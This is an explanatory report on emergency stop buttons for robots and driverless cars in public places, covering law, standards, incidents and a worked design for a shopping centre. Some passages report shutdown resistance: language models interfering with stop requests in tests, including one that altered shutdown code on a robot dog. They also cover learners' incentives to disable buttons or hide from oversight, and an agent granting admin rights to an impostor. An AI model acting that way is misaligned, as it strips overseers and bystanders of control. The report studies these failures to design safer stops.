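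Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a person who makes no mistakes, and that it does strictly better if it is unsure whether its action will turn out good or bad. A robot that is certain of its own judgment has no reason to wait for someone who might make a mistake. Making it less certain strengthens the incentive to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

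The game covers one decision and one person, and the robot can learn what that person wants only from the button press. If the robot could find out another way, it might do better to disable the button, learn more and then decide. Trial and error can lead a learning robot to similar behaviour, though delivery robots may never make such a calculation explicitly.

### Why strangers are harder than operators

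A trained operator presses the same robot's stop button many times, so a designer can estimate how often that person is wrong. A stranger may press it only once, so the designer has only an average across frightened parents, bored teenagers and people who pressed the button by mistake. If strangers' presses had no connection with danger, the robot could learn nothing about danger from them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child "a big red off switch". This is a reasonable argument against giving that passenger a button that stops the car in traffic. It is a much weaker argument against a stop button on a slow delivery robot, because a toddler's false stop delays the robot by only half a minute, and the toddler may be the one whose coat is caught in the wheel.

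Strangers also know different things from the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make it worthwhile for a machine to bypass even a person who reasons faultlessly. In one example, a program helps someone delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and the program knows which system its code is for. New-system code can crash an old computer, while old-system code does little damage on a new one. Running old-system code without asking, and asking only about new-system code, is worth 1.75 on average. Always asking is worth only 1, because the user has to answer without seeing the code.

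A bystander may see a foot under the wheel that the robot's sensors have missed, but not know that the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre. An operator with a camera view and a list of deliveries may know both. When the person knows everything the robot knows, the robot loses nothing by always deferring. When the person knows only some of it, giving them more information can sometimes make the robot defer less, so a screen explaining the robot's task won't necessarily make it defer more. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking takes no time or effort, whereas a shopper may have to cross an arcade to answer.

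Safe interruptibility has an advantage when strangers can press the stop, because its definition covers any pattern of interruptions. A Q-learning robot that records its stops properly doesn't need to judge whether the person pressing the button is sensible. However, Orseau and Armstrong say they aim to permit interruptions only in the ways the machine's designers specify, not to let just anyone interrupt it. The designers of a public stop would therefore have to permit interruptions by anyone within reach of the button.

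### A stop that needs no consent

An engineer could reply that none of this matters if the button bypasses the learning controller, the software that chooses the robot's movements. A wired button that cuts power to the motors works whatever the controller does. Perez similarly favours external layers of control that don't rely on the system they stop to comply.

A wired stop is a good defense against direct interference. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, though seven recent models failed to comply only 1.4 percent of the time in *ShutdownMod*, where Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of real programming sessions. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model steering a robot dog interfered in 3 of 10 physical trials. Its methods included changing the shutdown code after it saw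 someone press the button, which it could not have done if the stop had been wired.

But the controller still determines where the robot goes and how it stands. The robot could park with its button against a wall, turn its back to people if the button is on its chest, or stay too far away for anyone to reach it. Langlois and Everitt call this pattern an adversarial state incentive, in which a learner does better by moving into situations where overrides constrain it less. They give hiding from oversight as an example.

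If the robot's learned behavior halves the chance that someone can reach the button, the chance that a needed stop happens falls from 51 percent in the opening illustration to about 26 percent, even though the circuit still passes every test.

Such habits would be hard to spot, because a considerate robot also keeps its distance from people. The owner could record how often someone standing nearby could have reached a button, and compare the figure on the same route before and after each software update. If it fell from 80 to 60 percent with no change in the crowds, the owner should find out why before installing the update on other robots. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the controller, one on data that includes the button presses and one on data without them, and compare where they stop and which way they face.

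Buttons on opposite sides of the robot would make turning away useless. The designer can also set the speed limit and parking positions outside the learning controller, so training can't change them. Keeping the controller fixed while the robot is in service prevents it from learning new behavior between updates. But if the manufacturer retrains it on logs from the whole fleet, presses at one corner could change how every robot behaves, so the check has to be repeated after each retraining.

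## The stop controls autonomous machines now carry in public

The stop controls available to bystanders vary by machine and country. Japan requires a stop button on every pavement delivery robot, within easy reach from the front and the back. Waymo's driverless taxis have no such button on the outside. A humanoid's stop control may be on its body, on a handheld controller or in an app.

### Opening a taxi door

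Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains to trained police officers and firefighters how to keep one of the company's driverless Jaguars from moving. The simplest way is to open a door, because the car won't drive itself while any door is open. If the doors are locked, responders can phone a 24-hour hotline and ask staff to unlock them, or break a window if they can't wait. They should then leave a door open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. They should also chock the wheels, since the car can roll even when it isn't driving itself.

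Most of the controls inside the car don't do what a driver would expect.

| Control | Effect in autonomous mode |
|---|---|
| Any door | Opening it prevents the car from driving itself |
| "Disengage" buttons on the steering wheel | Start a call with Waymo staff |
| Start-stop button | Doesn't turn the car off |
| Gear selector and parking brake | Don't respond |

To drive the car away, a responder has to call the staff, give their name and agency, and ask for manual mode. The staff may check the responder's identity before they agree. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) sets out the same steps. The 2025 guide adds that responders can scan a QR code on the front side windows to reach the hotline.

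The door is the only one of these controls that is much use to a bystander. A bystander can't safely open the door of a moving car, but opening the door of a stationary one could prevent it from setting off again. The woman under the Cruise taxi suffered her most avoidable injuries when it started moving again. Waymo says its cars brake to a full stop after any collision they detect, so the door would matter most when the car had misjudged what happened. But few passers-by will have read the guide for emergency services in which Waymo explains what opening a door does, and the door may be locked.

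In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco pulled away even though a police officer had stopped it. Perez classes this as a system resisting a stop. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over. That explanation is more ordinary, but the car's movement would have looked much the same to the officer in either case.

### When people need the car to move

Early one Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video in which a woman pleads with the car to go and a man suggests getting into it. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the QR code. He got into the car about 30 seconds later, then took nearly a minute to disengage the self-driving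 system and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

A stop button would not have helped here, because the car had already stopped. A button that let any stranger drive it away would have cleared the road sooner, but it would also have made the car easier to steal. Waymo's identity check is therefore reasonable for manual driving, though it would be a poor idea for stopping. The brake-release levers suggested earlier would let people push a light delivery robot out of an ambulance's way without letting them drive it.

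Waiting for remote help becomes a bigger problem when many cars need it at once. According to Axios, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer the cars' requests for guidance but don't steer them. If every car sent a request at the same moment and each took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait about 21 minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The surge in requests caused delays, and the stationary cars added to the congestion. In August 2023, about ten Cruise taxis had stopped together in the city's North Beach district, which Cruise blamed on an overloaded mobile network. Stopping to wait for help is sensible for a single car, but many cars doing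 so at once can block a street.

Since July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, has required driverless car companies to maintain an emergency phone line for officials and give responders beside a car a two-way voice link to a remote operator. Companies must also direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official electronic notice. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires them to answer responders' calls within 30 seconds. A passer-by can phone 911, but that adds another conversation before anyone at the company hears about the problem.

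### The traffic cone

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that anyone could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed put until someone took the cone off. The group, Safe Street Rebel, spread the method online to protest against the expansion of robotaxis, and Waymo called the practice vandalism.

The cone worked because the car's sensors and software treated it as an obstruction, so people had learned to trigger the car's protective stop on purpose. It needed no key or account, and an onlooker could see at once why the car wasn't moving. It was a poor safety device because using it on a moving car meant stepping into the road in front of the car, and the company could disable it with a software update, perhaps without meaning to.

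The protesters' success shows how quickly the public can learn an unofficial way to stop a machine. It doesn't show what people would do in an emergency, because the protesters wanted to hold up traffic. Leaving out a stop button doesn't protect a company from false stops, and it leaves people who really need to stop the car without a usable method, since they are unlikely to have a cone.

### Japan's button for delivery robots

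Since April 2023, Japan has allowed remotely operated small vehicles, a class that includes delivery robots, to use pavements under much the same rules as pedestrians. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023), they may be up to 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, with a top speed of 6 kilometres per hour. Each must carry an emergency stop button, a registration number and a sign identifying the vehicle type.

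Article 1-7 of the regulations under Japan's Road Traffic Act specifies the emergency stop button, as the economy ministry (METI) sets out in *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*. People must be able to push the button easily from both the front and the rear of the vehicle, and it must contrast strongly with its surroundings in lightness, hue or saturation. Before using the robot on the road, its owner must notify the prefecture's public safety commission of several details, including the position of the emergency stop.

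The regulation specifies where the button goes but not who may press it. The button's purpose is clearer from Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024), which defines "remote" as too far away to stop the vehicle at once, generally more than one or two metres. The operator is therefore out of the button's reach by definition. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) gives the operator's absence as the reason for requiring notification, because police officers need to know whom to contact.

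Only someone beside the robot, such as a police officer, an employee or a passer-by, can use the button. So Japan requires a stop that passers-by can physically use, but does not expressly permit them to use it. It does expressly allow police officers to stop or move the robot to prevent danger.

The contrast requirement is also looser than ISO 13850. A red robot with a white button could satisfy it, although someone looking for an emergency stop would probably expect it to be red. Manufacturers would do better to meet both rules.

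The button is hard to reach from either end when the robot is moving at its legal top speed of 1.67 metres per second, which is faster than an ordinary walk. Someone two metres behind it who jogs at 2.5 metres per second needs 2.4 seconds to catch up, and someone in front has to stand in its path. The button is easier to reach from either end when the robot has slowed down or is stuck against a person, which is also when a late press can still help.

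### Rules for delivery robots elsewhere

Other countries put more weight on approving the robot or identifying its owner. South Korea has let certified outdoor robots use pavements since November 2023. A separate Korean law on information technology, which Perez describes, allows the head of a central government agency to require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Such an order could be useful if a whole fleet had a dangerous fault, but it would be far too slow to help a pedestrian whose foot is under a wheel.

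In the United States, Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017, and many other states followed. These laws typically require brakes that bring the robot to a controlled stop and a marker with the owner's contact details and an identification number. Bystanders can phone the owner, but the laws typically don't require a button that lets them stop the robot themselves.

Europe has no single set of rules for robots on pavements. General machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines, and countries apply their own traffic laws. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) that Germany has no safety standard for everyday encounters between robots and the public. A manufacturer there can borrow from standards for cleaning robots or personal care robots, but has to decide how far they apply when a robot meets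 a child on a pavement.

### The humanoid on its back

The technology columnist Mala Bhargava writes in Mint that a humanoid robot lost its remote connection during a live demonstration at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. It collapsed onto its back and kept jerking as if it were having a seizure, and technicians had to pin it down to switch it off. Bhargava gives the incident a few sentences in an opinion column and names no robot or witness, so the details are uncertain. She mentions no injuries.

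If the account is right, the robot should have been easier to stop than usual, because it was already on the floor. A watchdog timer like the one on the New York trash barrels would probably have stopped it without anyone touching it. A second, independent transmitter might have done the same. Instead, the technicians had to get within reach of its arms and legs, as the staff at Haidilao did earlier in the year. Trained people may accept that risk at an exhibition, but a parent shouldn't have to hold down a 70-kilogram machine to reach its switch.

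Bhargava wants every companion robot to have a physical switch that cuts power to its movement and works without Wi-Fi. That would have worked for the robot on its back, but a standing robot that lost power could fall on someone. The button could instead start a controlled descent, and an independent timer could cut the power a few seconds later, whether or not the descent has succeeded. If the robot is already lying down, the timer can cut the power immediately.

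Standards haven't settled how these emergency stops should work. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards. The international standard for balancing robots isn't due until about 2028. Until then, one manufacturer's emergency stop button can make a robot freeze upright while another's makes it go limp.

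### How one project tested the buttons

Memmesheimer and colleagues spent three years evaluating robots for public places. They tested a litter collector for parks, a sweeper for a pedestrian underpass and Pepper, a talking robot that recommended books in a library. Everyone involved agreed at the outset to check that each robot had a working emergency stop button.

The panel tested the litter collector on 56 square metres of artificial lawn in Stuttgart and the sweeper in a closed-off part of the underpass at Ulm's main station. Both robots stopped immediately when someone pressed the button. Pepper stayed attached to its charger, so there was little movement to stop. The researchers report these results as passes but don't give stopping distances or the number of presses. A pass shows that the button was connected that day, but a button that failed one time in twenty would usually pass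 too.

The project ended its safety tests before moving to more realistic trials, on the grounds that the robots hadn't changed. But the trials put the robots among different people. In Munich, the litter collector worked on a public lawn in front of a museum, among passers-by who had never seen it. Most kept their distance, and nobody tested whether they could find the button. The safety tests therefore covered the signal and the brakes, but not whether a bystander would notice the danger, reach the control and press it.

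The evaluation panel made its own test objects because industrial ones represent healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. Its set included stand-ins for a standing and a squatting five-year-old, as well as a hiking pole and the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill. The litter collector's camera detected most of the objects but missed the grill leg. Only the robot's bumper counted as a safety device, so the protective stop was sure to act only when a person was touching the robot.

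The panel also found that the robot's coloured status lights weren't always easy to understand. If designers use a light to confirm a stop, bystanders may not know that its colour means "stopped".

Speed made the greatest difference. The litter collector moved at 0.3 metres per second in autonomous mode. If it braked at the same rate as the delivery robot, the earlier formula would give a bystander about 6.5 seconds to apply the brakes in time to stop it before it reached someone two metres away, compared with 0.36 seconds at Japan's maximum speed. But the collector also had a faster mode for remote driving, in which the force of a collision exceeded the acceptable limit. A test of its emergency stop should use that mode, because the button has to work at the robot's highest speed.

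### Who the law lets press the button

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop systems it classes as high-risk, but it gives control of the stop to people chosen by the organisation using the system. Perez explains that the manufacturer must build in the stop and the organisation assigns staff to oversee the system. The organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Neither public authorities nor bystanders, such as shoppers, may operate the stop. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

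The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is closer to what a bystander needs. It keeps the existing rule that most machines must have an emergency stop that people can clearly see, identify and reach quickly. It also provides for a supervisor who can stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. Because these requirements apply to the machine, the manufacturer has to provide the button even if nobody has decided which members of the public may use it. Whether a bystander can reach it depends on the risk assessment and on how seriously the manufacturer considers bystanders.

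The U.S. Congress is considering a different kind of stop. Two members introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting two other senior officials. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

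The bill addresses large AI models and the companies that run them, so it would not help a person caught by a delivery robot. It was still with a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in early October. An order to shut down a model could strand robots that depend on it, so their makers would need a safe state that works without the model.

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Only three of those apply to a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, the Korean law and a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026. The Vietnamese law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets government agencies require the same. All three laws give the power to stop a system to companies, their staff or officials. Perez left out traffic codes, which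 excluded Japan's rule on delivery robots, although that rule does more for a bystander than any of the forty documents.

None of these laws gives bystanders a right to stop an autonomous machine, but that doesn't make stopping one illegal. Most legal systems offer some defence to a person who interferes with property to save someone from injury, but a bystander would have to rely on it afterwards, perhaps in a dispute with the robot's owner. Transport for London's byelaws already allow people to stop an escalator in an emergency. A similar sentence in a city's rules for delivery robots would cost nothing and give legal backing to the sign on the machine.

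### What the incident count can support

In Perez's count of AI incidents, no stop took place in 972 of 1,213 cases, or 80 percent. Someone could have used an existing stop in 340 of the 972. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either no one had the legal authority to carry it out or the technology was missing.

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
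| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Physical harm is the exception, with technology missing in 51 of 64 cases. Of those 51, 18 involved chatbots and similar programs, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Another 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots, so only 24 concern the kinds of machine a bystander might stop.

One of those robots shows how the coding can mislead a designer. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The child suffered a scrape and minor bruising. Perez counts this as a gap in technology because the robot lacked adequate real-time hazard detection, but that gap is a missing protective stop. The technology for a push button already existed in 2016, and although a button might not have prevented the first contact, it could have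 kept the robot from driving on.

The coding itself is also uncertain. The two language models that did it, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Since most cases had no stop, the models would often have agreed by luck. Perez therefore gives Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

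$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

His value of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement. The models agreed in 60 percent of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, compared with about 41 percent expected by chance. The table depends on the choice between legal and technical gaps, for which there is no such figure. Perez settled disagreements over physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 cases in which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious. He changed five of them, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

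Better coding wouldn't remove the bias towards incidents that nobody stopped in time, and that bias can be large. As an invented example, suppose people stop the machine in 900 of 1,000 dangerous moments but report only 2 percent of those stops, because nothing much happened. They report 72 percent of the 100 moments in which nobody stops it. The database then contains 18 stops and 72 failures to stop. Its entries show no stop 80 percent of the time, which matches Perez's headline figure, even though people stopped the machine in 90 percent of the dangerous moments.

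The count is more useful as a collection of failures than as a rate. Only 32 of the 241 stops in it came from a technical cut-off acting in real time. The rest came from companies, courts, agencies and service providers, which usually act after someone has reported a problem. They can keep a dangerous model of robot off the streets, but they act too late to free someone it has already caught.

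## A worked design for robots in a shopping centre

The shopping centre and its numbers in this example are imaginary, and nobody has built or tested the system. The centre has two floors, each with a 240-metre walkway that fire doors divide into four sections. It has six cleaning robots, twelve delivery robots and one humanoid that greets visitors. The robots come from four manufacturers.

Every robot has stop buttons, and wall stations along the walkways serve as zone stops, each halting all the robots in its section. Anyone may use the buttons or the zone stops, but only staff may use the control that halts all 19 robots at once. While the centre is open, no robot moves faster than 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, someone who sees a robot two metres from a person and heading towards them has nearly four seconds to stop it.

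### Precedents for stopping a whole area

Petrol stations already let customers shut down machines they don't own. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Emergency Disconnect Switches* requires a switch more than 20 and less than 100 feet (6 to 30 metres) from the pumps. The switch cuts power to every pump and to other electrical equipment in the hazardous area around them. If a station has several switches, they must be linked, and someone has to reset them by hand.

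The minimum distance lets a person act without walking into the fire, much as a wall button keeps people clear of a robot's arms.

California requires unstaffed stations to put the switch where customers can easily reach it and to have another at each island of pumps. Its rule for staffed stations doesn't mention customers. The fire code of British Columbia (2018) similarly requires a main shut-off that attendants and emergency responders can reach, and another switch for self-service pumps. Regulators evidently let the public use an area stop where there may be no employee to do so. These rules don't show how often customers find the switch during a fire.

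The shopping centre keeps its wall stations at least two metres from door openers, lift buttons and fire alarm call points, so that people are less likely to confuse them. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button that shuts down a whole room. It is often beside the exit, and operators tell stories of visitors who pressed it thinking it would open the door. Where the American electrical code calls for such a button, it must be within reach of authorised staff and emergency responders. Restricting access to the room keeps strangers out, but people with a pass can still press the button by mistake or on purpose. In 2007 a contractor at the Californian grid operator's data centre broke the cover over one and pressed it deliberately.

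Some mines give people who enter an area with driverless trucks a portable radio device that can stop the trucks nearby. Nobody has to look for a button, but this works only because the mine controls who comes in and trains them. The centre can give such devices to its guards, but not to shoppers. A guard walks in and out of range all day, so the robots can't stop every time they lose the device's signal. The portable stop can therefore only supplement the wall stations.

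### Robot buttons and wall stations

*Wireless E-Stopping Improves Safety Around Warehouse Robots*, a marketing piece from FORT Robotics, which sells radio stops, describes a warehouse where every robot had a stop button. The owner still wanted a way to stop them all at once, because pressing each button took time and walking up to a moving robot could be dangerous. A shopping centre has the same problem, but must also provide for a person who is caught by a robot and can't reach a stop button on the wall.

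| | Button on the robot | Wall station |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | That robot | The two or three robots in the section |
| How far away it is | Within arm's reach of someone beside the robot | No more than 10 metres along the walkway |
| How the signal travels | By a short wire | By wire, then by radio |
| Main weakness | Moving arms, or a robot with its button out of reach | The time it takes to walk there |
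| When it helps most | The robot has caught someone | Nobody can safely approach the robot |

Each 60-metre section has three wall stations, 20 metres apart. Noticing the danger and walking ten metres takes about ten seconds, during which a robot travels five metres. The wall stations are therefore too slow to prevent most collisions, and are more useful for stopping a robot that keeps striking things or is dragging something.

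The sections are small because the cost of a false stop grows faster than the number of robots. Suppose a guard takes $w$ minutes to arrive and then one minute to check and restart each of $n$ robots. The first robot is out of service for $w + 1$ minutes, the second for $w + 2$, and so on. Together they lose

$$T = nw + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

minutes. If the guard arrives in three minutes, a press costs 9 robot-minutes in a section with two robots, 15 in a section with three, and 247 if it stops all 19. If pranksters press each of the 24 stations once a month, the robots lose about 54 hours a year between them. They would lose nearly 1,200 hours if every station stopped the whole centre.

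The three stations in a section share a two-channel fail-safe circuit, which feeds a radio transmitter with a backup battery. A cut cable halts two or three slow robots, a minor disruption that is acceptable because it reveals the fault at once. The transmitter sends authenticated heartbeats, and robots brake after missing two and need a reset after missing ten. Near a fire door, robots respond to the stations on both sides because a shopper won't know where one section ends.

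Because the robots come from four manufacturers, the centre has to make it a condition of purchase that every robot has the same type of receiver, wired directly to its stop circuit. The *RoMi-H CHART Framework*, from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, requires each supplier's fleet software to report less urgent information (its robots' locations, battery levels and faults) to one shared system. The shopping centre does the same so that guards can see every robot on one screen, but the stop signal doesn't pass through that system, because one software fault could then disable every wall station.

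### The button, its sign and who can reach it

The trigger is a red, palm-sized button on a yellow plate, without a lid. One push latches it. A separate sign above the wall button reads STOP ROBOTS, because people in a shopping centre could mistake a lone red button for a fire alarm. California similarly requires emergency switches at petrol stations to carry the words EMERGENCY FUEL SHUTOFF, and the City of Seattle requires letters at least 3 inches (76 millimetres) high on the signs. Smaller text on the robot sign says that anyone may press the button and that nobody will have to pay for an honest mistake. People can read this on an ordinary day while they wait for the lift.

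Wall buttons sit 0.9 metres above the floor. American accessibility standards set the upper limit for a wheelchair user's unobstructed reach at 48 inches (1.22 metres) and suggest 36 inches (0.91 metres) for children aged three or four. The buttons' height satisfies both limits and falls within the range in ISO 13850. Small children may press the buttons for fun, but the centre accepts this because a child may be the only person nearby. Perez imagines a child alone with an overheating connected oven, unable to turn it off without an account.

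The same American standards call for controls that people can work with one hand, without twisting, and with no more than 22 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. Some industrial buttons may be stiffer, so the centre should check the force before buying. A wheelchair user needs about 0.8 by 1.2 metres of clear floor in front of the station, so the centre keeps benches, plants and parked robots out of that space.

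Each robot has stop buttons facing front and rear, about 0.7 metres above the floor. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, showed people two delivery robots, the smaller of which measured no more than 68 centimetres in any direction. A robot that size needs a short mast to hold the buttons at the right height, and the mast also makes them easier to see in a crowd.

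Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight people who work on robots. Those who work on robots said that companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong. Han and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that stopped on a dropped kerb and prevented a wheelchair user from getting off the road. When she complained, some people accused her of whining because no car had hit her.

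A stopped robot can itself create a danger, and a wheelchair user may be unable to push it aside. The centre's robots wait until a ramp is clear and then cross it without pausing. If someone presses the button while a robot is on a ramp, the guards' screen marks the call as urgent. Before opening, the centre should pay wheelchair users, blind people and deaf people to try the buttons, while the buttons are still cheap to change.

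### Stopping a humanoid without walking up to it

Suppose the humanoid is 1.31 metres tall, like the AgiBot X2, and performs inside a marked circle with a radius of one metre. If it takes a half-metre step outwards from the edge and falls in the same direction, its head lands about 2.8 metres from the centre. An outstretched arm could reach farther, so a railing stands 3.5 metres from the centre, with a stop button on each of its four posts. Anyone at the railing is within three metres of a button and can press it without coming within reach of the robot's arms.

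An attendant stands at the railing during every performance with a portable stop that sends a heartbeat signal to the humanoid. If the signal is lost because the attendant wanders off or the device's battery dies, the humanoid sits down. A machine that can fall on a child should run only while someone is watching it, though the same arrangement would be a nuisance on a cleaning robot that works alone.

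The humanoid also has buttons on its chest and back, in case a child slips under the railing or the robot catches the attendant. Its hands are soft and can't grip. A greeter doesn't need to hold anything, and leaving out the grip is more dependable than designing a way to release it.

### What each robot does when it stops

| Robot | On a press | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Cuts power to the brushes at once, brakes, then cuts power to the wheels. Springs set the wheel brakes and close the water valve | A turning brush could keep pulling at a scarf, and a leaking tank could make people slip |
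| Delivery robot | Brakes, then cuts power to the wheels while springs hold the brakes on | It stays upright without power, and a late parcel harms nobody |
| Humanoid | Finishes its step, sits on a low box and cuts power to its joints. A separate timer cuts power after five seconds in any case | It would fall if it lost power while standing, and the timer still works if the software has failed |

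Both kinds of wheeled robot have the hold-to-release brake lever suggested earlier. Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC* describes a mode in which the company's warehouse robots stop and release their brakes so that people can push them out of the way. That makes sense on a level warehouse floor, but on the shopping centre's ramps a robot with its brakes released could roll away. Magazino's robots also finish handling the current item before they stop, whereas the centre's robots must abandon their task when a bystander presses the emergency stop, because the task may be what is hurting someone.

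No standard yet covers a humanoid robot that stops by sitting down. The centre relies mainly on the railing and treats the sitting as an extra safeguard.

### Lights, voices and the guard

When someone presses a wall button, a lit panel shows STOPPING. It changes to ROBOTS STOPPED only after every robot in the section has confirmed from its own sensors that it is still. If any robot hasn't confirmed this within three seconds, the panel shows KEEP AWAY, ROBOT STILL MOVING. A loudspeaker announces each message for people who can't see the panel. Each robot also has the same lights and its own loudspeaker.

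Speech may also help get people's attention. Han and colleagues cite a study in a Japanese shopping mall in which roughly half of the passers-by ignored a humanoid robot unless it asked them aloud not to ignore it. People who have just seen a machine hit someone will probably need less prompting.

Pressing the emergency stop also calls the control room and the nearest guard. The message "A guard is coming" plays only after a guard accepts the call. If nobody accepts within 30 seconds, the call goes to an outside monitoring company that can look through the cameras and send an ambulance. A separate button on the station opens a voice line, but nobody has to speak for the stop to work. The voice line has a precedent at unstaffed fuel sites, where State of Oregon's *Cardlock Fueling* requires a fire alarm device, a free telephone or another approved way to notify the fire department.

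Guards who see hundreds of pranks may stop taking the calls seriously. Perez describes a chemical release that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with the pipes. So in the shopping centre, the call opens with a live picture of the robots, and the guard has to record what happened before restarting them.

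### When the fire alarm sounds

During a fire, a robot that stops in the wrong place can hold a fire door open or block an exit. *In case of fire*, by the warehouse robot maker MiR, advises owners to plan so that robots don't stop in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers or first aid equipment.

DIBt's *Allgemeine Bauartgenehmigung Nr. Z-6.500-2559* (2026), a German approval for fire doors on conveyor lines, gives the clearest order of events. When the alarm sounds, no more goods may enter the door's closing area, and the conveyor must clear any goods already inside. The conveyor then stops and the door closes. The conveyor's backup power must be independent of the door's and last at least long enough to clear the closing area. A timer can force the door to close after no more than 120 seconds.

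The approval applies to conveyors that run on a fixed track, but the order also suits robots that roam freely. When the fire alarm sounds, robots brake where they are if they are away from doors and exits. They normally drive close to the wall, so most of the walkway stays free. A robot in a doorway moves out at 0.3 metres per second, with its protective stops active, and then halts. Travelling three metres takes ten seconds. The robot's battery serves as the backup power, so a robot that is low on charge is not allowed to enter a doorway.

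The fleet software can do much of this in normal operation. *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), guidance from the Austrian accident insurer AUVA, explains that the central controller tracks each vehicle's position and coordinates vehicles with fire doors and lifts. But the network may fail in a fire, so the centre should also have a direct link between the robots and every fire door they use. Hörmann, a door maker, sells a door controller that communicates with vehicles directly (*Brandschutz beim Einsatz von fahrerlosen Transportsystemen*).

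Some warehouses have connected robots to fire alarms. *Top Loading ASRS Pre incident Planning* describes a robotic storage system whose overhead smoke detectors automatically recall the robots. This is reasonable for robots that work on top of a storage grid, but in a shopping centre a long drive back to base would take them through an escaping crowd. MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* advertises another company's add-on that sends robots out of chosen zones and lets them resume their tasks afterwards. The shopping centre's robots don't resume by themselves, because someone may have fallen in front of one.

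A bystander's press of the stop button takes priority over the fire alarm. If someone has stopped a robot in a fire doorway, it stays there when the alarm sounds, because it may be on someone's foot. People then have to release the brake with the lever and push the robot clear. To make this conflict rare, the cleaning robots stay in one section during opening hours, and a delivery robot enters a doorway only when it has room to leave on the other side.

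### Resets, records and tests

Anyone can release a latched button, but only a guard can restart a robot. The guard walks round the robot, looks underneath it, asks whoever pressed the button what they saw, and then turns a key on the robot and enters a personal code. If someone pressed a button at a wall station, the guard does this for each robot in turn. The system accepts no spoken or typed request in place of the key. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

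If a robot has hurt someone, a guard may not restart it. The duty manager keeps it out of service until the manufacturer has found and fixed the cause. American regulators did much the same with the Boeing 737 MAX. According to Perez, no aircraft could fly again until it had received the required corrections.

Having guards restart robots costs money. A3, a trade association for the automation industry, notes that a robot is less useful if a worker has to restart it after every emergency stop, and that some new robots restart automatically after a safety stop. The centre allows automatic restarts after a protective stop, for example once a shopper has stepped out of the robot's path. It doesn't allow them after someone presses the emergency stop, because the robot can't detect why the person pressed it.

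When someone presses a stop button, the robot records the time, the button used, its speed and position, how long it took to stop, and who restarted it. Guards classify the press as needed, an honest mistake, a prank, a fault or unknown. Staff also review every bumper contact in which nobody pressed a button, to find missed stops.

| Test | How often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button on every robot | Daily, alternating front and rear | A hidden fault lasts two days at most |
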